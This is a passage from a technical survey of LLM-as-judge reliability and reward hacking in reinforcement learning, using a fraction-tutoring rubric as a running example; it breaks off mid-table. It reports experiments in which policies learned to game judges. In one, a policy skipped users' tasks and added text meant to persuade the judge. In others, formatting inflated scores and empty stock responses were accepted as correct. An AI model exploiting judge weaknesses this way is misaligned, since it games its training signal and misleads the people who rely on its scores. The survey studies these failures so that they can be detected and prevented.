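These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Over 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points. The changes that cancel out look like noise, but the remaining imbalance suggests bias and was statistically significant for both judges.

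One step in the construction probably biases the results the other way. The rewriting sometimes changed which answer was better, so Zhou and colleagues checked most kinds of pair with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept only those for which its ranking still matched the original human one. In the length test, 291 of 500 pairs remained. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's tests and one of the strongest for length. Some pairs may have been discarded because the cue swayed Gemini's ranking, and those are the pairs most likely to sway other judges too.

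A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how easily cues sway it. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, were almost equally accurate before the edits, at 83.1 and 83.0 percent. The cues overturned 23.3 percent of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4 percent of the other's.

### Preference for a model's own text

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because answers by two models usually also differ in quality. Soumik compared answers by Gemini and Claude and found that judges didn't consistently favour answers from their own model family. Even a consistent preference wouldn't have established self-preference, since one model may have written better answers.

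Another test keeps the answers fixed and changes their stated source. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told Qwen3 4B that an answer came from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, and its verdicts were 91.2 percent consistent. Adding an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter lowered consistency slightly more, to 89.2 percent. So this small judge reacted to extra text, but there is no sign that it reacted to the names in particular. The test does not show whether a judge favours its own style when answers are unlabelled.

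### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on ten strings that contain no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution. They gave the judges a question, a correct reference answer and one of these strings as the response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. The researchers had noticed such strings fooling a judge during training, when the policy began to produce little else.

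On a set of questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted an average of 66 percent of these empty responses, GPT-4o accepted 10 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1 percent. Larger models did not always accept fewer. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 51 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 9 percent.

This failure is more basic than favouring responses with headings. The judges had an answer key and a yes-or-no question, and the response contained nothing to misunderstand. A judge of teaching usually has no answer key, but its task is different, and a rubric that asks for a worked example might make an empty response easier to reject.

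### Whether reasoning first helps

Many judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally harder to sway, but those models also differ from the others in size and training. Jayarao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same small Qwen3 models.

Reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter judge about 10 points more accurate at picking the better answer. Most of the gain came from difficult comparisons. Accuracy rose only from 95.1 to 96.1 percent on ordinary chat, but from 60.1 to 78.8 percent on a harder set of chat questions. The judge's robustness also rose, from 73.9 to 83.5 percent when a bad answer was made longer and from 83.4 to 91.3 percent when the order of the answers was swapped. Reasoning took less than twice the computation. On safety questions, however, the judge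 did better with a specific written rubric and no reasoning than with reasoning and no rubric.

In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both preferences were still strong. A more elaborate procedure combined reasoning with a five-part rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, but Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still have a bias that an optimiser could exploit.

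Zhao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect judges against empty answers and sometimes made them more vulnerable. Reasoning is probably worth the modest extra computation, especially when the judge has to follow an argument, as in the first criterion of the fraction rubric, but it doesn't make the judge safe to optimise against.

### Turning the design into an alarm

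The same kind of edit can help to diagnose a suspicious rise in scores. The Evaluator Stress Test (Akter et al., 2026) separates a judge's sensitivity to format from its sensitivity to content. Suppose an AI tutor's scores have risen during training. A developer could make one version of its new lessons without the headings and praise, and another with the headings and praise intact but the explanations damaged. If the score falls sharply for the first version and barely changes for the second, the improvement was mostly in the format.

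The test's reported precision in reinforcement learning is 78.4 percent, so about one in five of its alarms would be false. Its reported recall is 81.7 percent, so it would miss nearly one in five real cases.

These two figures are weak evidence about how well the stress test would work on lessons. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives exactly the same figures for a different method, a set of six detectors. The researchers checked those detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, mostly from games and simulated robots. At least two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which a developer of a teaching judge lacks. The logic of the stress test is still sound, provided that the edits separate format from content.

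### Agreement with teachers

A judge could pass every test for surface bias and still be unable to identify good teaching. Researchers test this ability by comparing judges' assessments with those of people who assessed the same tutoring.

MRBench, a benchmark that Maurya and colleagues released in 2025, contains 192 conversations in which a pupil has made a mistake or is confused about mathematics. People labelled 1,596 replies by language models and human tutors on eight dimensions. These cover identifying the mistake, locating it, guidance, giving away the answer, coherence, tone, whether the pupil can act on the reply, and whether it sounds human. Maurya and colleagues found two fairly small models, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, unreliable as judges.

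That result may reflect those judges as much as it reflects pedagogy. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text, did worst of the 18 judges in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The cues overturned 42.4 percent of its correct verdicts, and a confident tone alone overturned 68.4 percent.

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) used much stronger judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT-5.2, to compare two mathematics tutors that ran on the same language model. In Kadir's own system, fixed rules determine each teaching move, such as refusing a hint until the pupil has tried the problem, and the model only supplies the wording. In the ordinary tutor, the model controls both. Six educators and six LLM judges applied the same five-point rubric to 24 pairs of dialogues. The educators preferred the rule-based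 tutor in 91.7 percent of comparisons, and the LLM judges preferred it in 79.2 percent.

The next table shows how far ahead the rule-based tutor was on each dimension, in points on the five-point scale.

| Dimension | Lead according to educators | Lead according to LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Trust and explainability | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Scaffolding and guidance | 1.99 | 1.84 |
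| Ethical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Feedback quality | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Tone and style | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Engagement | 1.17 | 1.44 |

The LLM judges and the educators agreed most closely on ethical reasoning and feedback quality. The LLM judges' scores showed a smaller difference in adaptivity than the educators' scores did, and a larger one in engagement and tone. To assess adaptivity, a judge has to follow what the pupil has understood and check whether the tutor responded to it. For example, one educator praised the rule-based tutor for switching to a pizza analogy when a pupil was badly stuck. Engagement and tone are easier to assess from the wording. The pattern is consistent with judges that detect style more readily than substance, though seven averages from one comparison can't establish this.

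The LLM judges' average scores were also higher than the educators' on all seven dimensions for both tutors, usually by a few tenths of a point. On adaptivity, they gave the ordinary tutor 0.59 points more than the educators did but the rule-based tutor only 0.20 more, which narrowed the gap between the two tutors. On tone, they gave the rule-based tutor a perfect 5.00, so further improvement in its tone could not raise the score.

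Averages can match even when raters disagree about individual dialogues, and Kadir doesn't report how often the educators agreed with one another. Of their 144 verdicts, 132 favoured the rule-based tutor, 10 favoured the ordinary one and 2 were ties. Two educators would therefore have agreed between 83 and 98 percent of the time, depending on how the 12 dissenting verdicts were spread over the dialogues. Verdicts handed out at random in the same proportions would agree about 85 percent of the time. The educators clearly agreed on which tutor was better overall, but it is unknown whether they agreed on which dialogues were the exceptions.

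Kadir's test is also limited because he was evaluating his own system and the educators thought one tutor was much better than the other. During training, a judge has to rank several drafts by the same policy, which are usually much more alike.

Learned reward models are another way to bring in teachers' judgment. For MathTutorBench, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained one that distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. Their benchmark also showed that a model's skill at solving problems doesn't translate directly into skill at teaching, so a score for correct mathematics would be a poor measure of teaching.

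The reward model learns whatever separates the two groups of replies, which leaves it open to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. If the experts happened to ask more questions, a tutor could raise its score just by adding questions. High accuracy on the teachers' replies would not reveal the problem, because no teacher in the data was trying to get a high score from the reward model.

### Average cases and best cases

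In all these experiments, researchers chose the edits in advance and usually tested them one at a time. A policy can combine headings, padding and a confident tone, and tests of single features don't show whether the effects accumulate. A policy can also learn when to use each feature. Soumik found that the preference for markdown varied with the topic, so a policy that formats selectively could gain more than an average over topics suggests.

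How often a judge accepts an empty answer depends heavily on which string is used. GPT-4o accepted the ten strings 10.4 percent of the time on average, but the most successful one 28.9 percent of the time. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 0.7 and 4.1 percent. A policy writes many thousands of answers in training, which is a far larger search than ten strings.

A trick that works 4 percent of the time gains a policy little on questions it can already answer, but it is the only source of reward on questions where every honest attempt fails. If the judge mistakenly rewards one empty answer in a GRPO group of 64 and gives the rest nothing, that answer's advantage is √63, or about 7.9, the largest possible for a group of that size.

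## Training runs checked by a second evaluator

A trick that fools a judge 4 percent of the time does harm only if a policy learns to use it. To check for this, researchers train a policy against one judge, save copies of it during training (*checkpoints*), and have a second evaluator grade each checkpoint's answers. If both scores rise together, the policy has probably learned something that both evaluators reward. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the second evaluator's score levels off or falls, the later gains probably come from the training judge's errors.

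### Two formulas from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later experiments have followed it. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It made 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against one of these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

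They measured how far the optimised policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. If R(d) is the average gold score, counted from zero at the start, the results fitted two formulas:

best of N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

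With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-N selection peaks at d = α/2β = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. In this method d depends only on N, the number of drafts, and those distances correspond to about 150 and about 24 million drafts. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

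Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons suffered less over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model didn't change the gold score at any given distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though according to the paper this result may depend on the training settings.

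The gold model is also a model, so it can be wrong too. The paper says that its experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models' errors may be correlated. A policy that exploited an error shared by the small model and the gold model would have looked like a success.

### Medical and scientific answers

Mahmoud and colleagues brought the design to rubrics, with a separate list of criteria for each question. Their reward is the score from the fraction lesson plus the term for faults, which have negative weights. If g_k is 1 when the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 when it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight, then

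reward = [ sum of w_k g_k over positive weights + sum of |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights ] / sum of all |w_k|.

Suppose the fraction rubric gained a fifth criterion, "gives the rule in place of a reason", with a weight of −3. The careful judge would find this fault only in the decorated draft, which would score 7/15 = 0.47, while the plain draft would score 11/15 = 0.73. But the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training had only positive weights, so the part of the formula that deals with faults never applied.

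The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 scientific ones. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini was a poorer judge of science than of medicine. In science it agreed with the panel on only 75.8 percent of criteria, and in 19.8 percent of its verdicts it gave credit that the panel refused.

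In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together.

A rising score mixes real improvement with new errors. To separate them, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that the training judge credited this time but hadn't credited last time. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this newly credited weight that all three panel models reject:

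exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

Suppose a policy's fraction lesson used to contain only a worked example. It now also has a check-in question and an empty explanation under the heading "Why it works". The lenient judge now gives 5 points for the explanation and 3 for the question. The panel rejects only the explanation, so the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

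| Subject | Rate with GPT-4o-mini as training judge | Rate with GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the policy was newly earning credit for was missing from its answers. Results were similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where this share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. More capable policies wrote better answers but exploited the weaker judge at a similar rate.

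These rates are probably underestimates, because an error isn't counted if even one panel model agrees with the training judge. The measure also misses some damage. If a policy moves from the plain draft to the decorated one, the lenient judge credits the explanation both times, so the loss of a real explanation isn't counted as a new credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that a stronger judge reduces hacking without eliminating it. The evidence that some hacking remains is weaker than the evidence for the reduction. Any judge makes some mistakes on answers that nobody has optimised, and some of those mistakes will appear among the new credits at every checkpoint. They could account for most of a flat rate of 15 to 21 percent, but a rate that climbs by 26 points is much harder to explain that way.

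The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training against GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, therefore still produced a net improvement on this test.

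### How the judges went wrong

For each of 53,447 false credits, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three groups of similar size, shown here with invented examples from a fraction lesson.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the lesson contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Works out 4 ÷ 2/3 and checks the answer by multiplying back" | The division, but no check |
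| Credit for something implied | 34.6% | "States that division asks how many pieces fit" | A drawing of four bars cut into pieces, with no such statement |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | "Explains why dividing by a number below 1 gives a larger answer" | A remark that fractions can make numbers bigger or smaller |

The judges' most common error, at 32.9 percent, was giving credit for a criterion that joined two requirements with "and" when only one was met. They did this even though their instructions told them to refuse credit if any part was missing.

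All these errors are generous readings that a tired human marker might also make. A teacher who sees the bars cut into pieces may well feel that the answer has made the point about division. The errors also suggest that a policy can get better at earning false credit without bizarre outputs, just by touching on more of the topics that a rubric might mention.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics and not from one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but the same two models diagnosed and sorted every case, which could have made the mixes look more alike than they were.

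### A signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, that needs no judge at all. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

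gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

If the policy gives a typical token in a lesson a probability of 60 percent with the rubric and 45 percent without it, the gap is log(0.45) − log(0.60) = −0.29. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like the ones it writes with it.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. A developer who watched the gap would have known roughly when to stop training.

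The signal works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it is given. When its instructions included the medical criteria, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training against GPT-4o-mini produced without them. Much of what the training could teach was therefore which criteria this kind of rubric tends to include.

The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric closely. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, which looks like steady progress. But when the researchers took the rubric away from the panel, the medical answers looked quite different.

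### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The three panel models compared the answers of the fully trained medical policy with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. They chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when they graded with the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they graded without it. Neither method produced a tie on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel chose the trained policy's answer with the rubric and the untrained model's answer without it.

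For the comparison without the rubric, each model scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave an overall score.

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

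GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge here, so poor grading can't be the main explanation. The policy learned to write answers that covered more of the rubric, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria by what they rewarded. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Those that reward the absence of errors or other faults carried 8.6 percent, and the remaining 1.1 percent fitted neither group.

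| What earns the credit | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Listing named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaving out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
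| Making no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer in one sentence. The policy improved much less at stating the right specific fact, which requires knowing it. This fits the effort model in the theory section, in which a policy gains the easiest points first.

Someone who writes criteria for a medical answer can list the facts it should contain, but can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. All four criteria in the fraction rubric also reward something that a lesson includes, so a lesson could make a false claim about decimals or run to three pages without losing a point.

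The instructions for grading without a rubric may have exaggerated the size of this effect. They emphasised factual correctness and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medicine, but it favours the untrained model's style. A patient who wanted every possibility laid out might have agreed with the rubric more often.

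Correctness may have fallen mainly because the policy made more claims overall, and so more false ones. When a policy's answer to a given question met more of the presence criteria, it tended to contain more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The additional false claims are still a problem for a reader who acts on them.

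On HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1 percent of the weight, training had a milder effect. The overall score without a rubric fell by 0.24, and the panel preferred the untrained model on 57 percent of the questions that didn't end in a tie. This fits the idea that an unbalanced rubric causes the damage, but HealthBench's different questions could also explain the result. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and say the next step is to change a rubric's balance and train again.

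Training against a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality, even as measured by graders without a rubric. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The science run with the stronger judge came closest to parity, but the trained policy still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons.

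### When both scores rise for a bad reason

In the runs described so far, the second evaluator detected the reward hacking, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which it did not.

Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores and then used those models as training judges. Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first, which they had learned to do from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. They trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

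Training with judges that didn't reason repeated the pattern seen in 2022. Every policy ended in severe reward hacking, and most earned the training judge's maximum score of 9 while their reference scores dropped. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and dropped later. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the drop.

The reference scores kept rising with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Anyone looking only at the two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

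The researchers then read the answers. In the Llama policy they examined, all 100 answers avoided the user's task and added text designed to convince a judge that the answer deserved a high score. The instructions for the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, already contained safeguards because early experiments had produced similar text. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still gave such answers high scores.

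The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower.

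This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which the 2022 experiments didn't capture. Four years later, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned such a strategy through ordinary training and used it against much larger judges.

One possible response is to check more carefully how well a training judge agrees with the reference judge before using it. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

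| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to the reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 85.1 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell in the end |
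| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement barely predicts the last column. The judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, while the reference judge detected no hacking with one whose agreement was nearly the lowest. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also report that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted whether training would exploit it. They worked with mathematics problems, seeded the policy's fine-tuning data with examples of tricks that can fool judges, and used a rule-based checker as the second evaluator.

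The result depended on whether the training judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues infer that such detailed supervision makes a judge more effective, and the slow early gains may well have been real. But a judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B may also learn its weaknesses. A trick that works on the small judge would then be more likely to work on the large one, and the rising reference score would partly reflect a shared weakness. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

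### An accident in one run out of sixteen

These experiments were designed to look for reward hacking, but the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident. Su's team was training four small models with four mixtures of rewards. In one of the sixteen runs, the proportion of answers that the judge marked correct on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5 percent to about 95 percent around step 400. The policy had trained only on questions from another set, HotpotQA, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the correct one.

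Since these questions have known answers, Su could use a simple second evaluator that searched each response for the reference answer or its main words. On a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the policy's responses correct, but the search found the answer in only 6.7 percent. Before training, the figures were 5.3 and 8.0 percent, so training had not made the policy's answers more accurate. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3 percent is so much lower than the peak of the training curve.

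The policy's responses had become longer, with headings, bold type, bullet points and invented background sections. GPT-4o graded the same responses five more times and marked 32 to 34 percent correct each time, so this was a stable bias rather than noise. Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content, and their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Part of that rise could have come from GPT-4o correcting answers as it rewrote them.

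GPT-4o had shown the weakest preference for markdown of any judge in Soumik's tests on fixed texts, so a developer might reasonably have picked it. The judges in those tests decided which of two equivalent answers was better, whereas Su's judge had to decide whether an answer matched a key. Su's policy also had hundreds of training steps to find a style that worked for that task.

Su's team replaced the judge's long instructions, which were full of examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt, and reports no hacking in many runs since. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because hacking was already rare. If hacking occurs in one run in sixteen, twenty runs in a row would have none about 27 percent of the time.

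Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each combination of judge and subject, so they couldn't measure how much the outcome varies from run to run. The pattern recurred in two subjects and with three sizes of policy, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the exact rates could easily be different in another run.

### How independent is the second evaluator?

A second evaluator can expose only errors that it doesn't share with the first, so a gap between their scores is more informative than agreement. If GPT-4o-mini judges that an answer meets a criterion and models from three other families or generations all disagree, GPT-4o-mini is probably wrong. The answer may be good when all the judges agree, but they may also share a weakness, as GPT-OSS-120B and its imitators did.

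Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges err together. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people on each item. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and grading with a rubric is a different task, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how large the problem could be for a panel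 like the one in the medical runs.

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect is strongest for models from the same provider. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which the Llama policies deceived on Arena-Hard-V2. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats agreement among judges as unreliable when they may all miss the same factual errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests AI agents for reward hacking, two LLM judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. People checked a small sample weighted towards difficult cases, and where the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the human one in 18 of 23 cases.

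The best defence of a model-based panel is to compare it with people, which Mahmoud and colleagues did using about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. On a measure where 100 is a perfect match, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. This supports treating the panel as a better judge than GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so when it disagrees with the panel, the expert labels give little reason to assume that the panel is right.

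Also, the answers the experts graded came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against any of these judges. The experts' labels therefore don't show how well the panel does on answers that a policy has spent hundreds of steps optimising, and the exploitation rate depends on those answers.

Headings and bold type can't influence Su's word search. It would miss a correct answer in unexpected words, but it was useful because it makes different mistakes from a language model. A developer of a fraction tutor could build a similar check for the arithmetic in a worked example. The nearest equivalent for the explanation above it is a person who reads a sample of the lessons, as Liu and colleagues did with their 100 answers.

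## Experiments that plant a bias or a habit

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting. Su's policy changed several features of its answers at once, and any of these changes could have made GPT-4o favour them. Nobody observes the true quality of the answers or knows at which step the exploitation began. An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by planting the bias. If the judge adds a known bonus for a known feature, the experimenter can subtract it afterwards and examine the remaining score.

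### A bonus for one known feature

Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to do this. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

One judge applies the rubric and gives the clean score, between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for the planted feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B.

Suppose the planted feature is self-praise. The careful judge gave the plain draft of the fraction lesson 0.67 and the decorated draft 0.58. If the decorated draft adds the sentence "This lesson explains the rule completely", its reward rises to 1.08, which is 0.41 above the plain draft, although its clean score is still 0.58.

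The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints to follow, or HealthBench's medical conversations. They planted one of four features at a time, which made eight settings across the two datasets. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout that divided the whole answer into three parts. The certain words were "empower" and its relatives in one dataset and closing phrases such as "feel free to ask" in the other.

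The clean score also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. CHERRL makes the planted bias visible, but the clean judge may well share other judges' bias towards length or markdown, which a policy could exploit at the same time.

### Dating the start of hacking

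Wang and colleagues track two signals to determine when hacking begins. The first is the gap between the average reward and the average clean score. Because the bonus is 0.5, the gap is half the share of answers that earn it, so a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five earns the bonus. The second signal is the share of top-scoring answers (those with a reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature according to fixed text-matching rules. The researchers smooth both signals over five steps and define the onset as the first step at which both pass a threshold.

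Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try twelve pairs, combining a minimum gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a minimum share of 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent. Each pair gives a step at which the hacking began. They take the most common step as the onset, and the range from the earliest to the latest indicates how suddenly the hacking began.

The policy learned to hack the reward in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Typically the reward then kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two settings, the policy didn't pick up blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in those kinds of answer for the policy to come across them in time.

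That is plausible, given how GRPO works. If one lesson in a thousand praises itself, about 98 percent of groups of 16 contain no such lesson, so the policy gets no information about the bonus from those groups.

### Which features the policy found first

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy exploits a feature sooner if the feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. They measure this tendency with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of the feature among good answers divided by its odds among poor answers. In each group, the odds are the number of answers that have the feature divided by the number that don't.

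Here is an invented example with 100 good and 100 poor fraction lessons.

| Feature | Good lessons with it | Good lessons without it | Poor lessons with it | Poor lessons without it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the pupil for the reason | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Praises itself | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 | 0.51 |

The odds that a lesson asks a question are 40/60 = 0.67 among good lessons and 25/75 = 0.33 among poor ones, so the odds ratio is 2. A policy learning to write good lessons will ask more questions anyway, and so will earn any bonus for questions more often. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor lessons, so a policy learning to write well will tend to use it less.

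The researchers classed an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and they counted only answers from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run.

| Dataset and planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over the twelve thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
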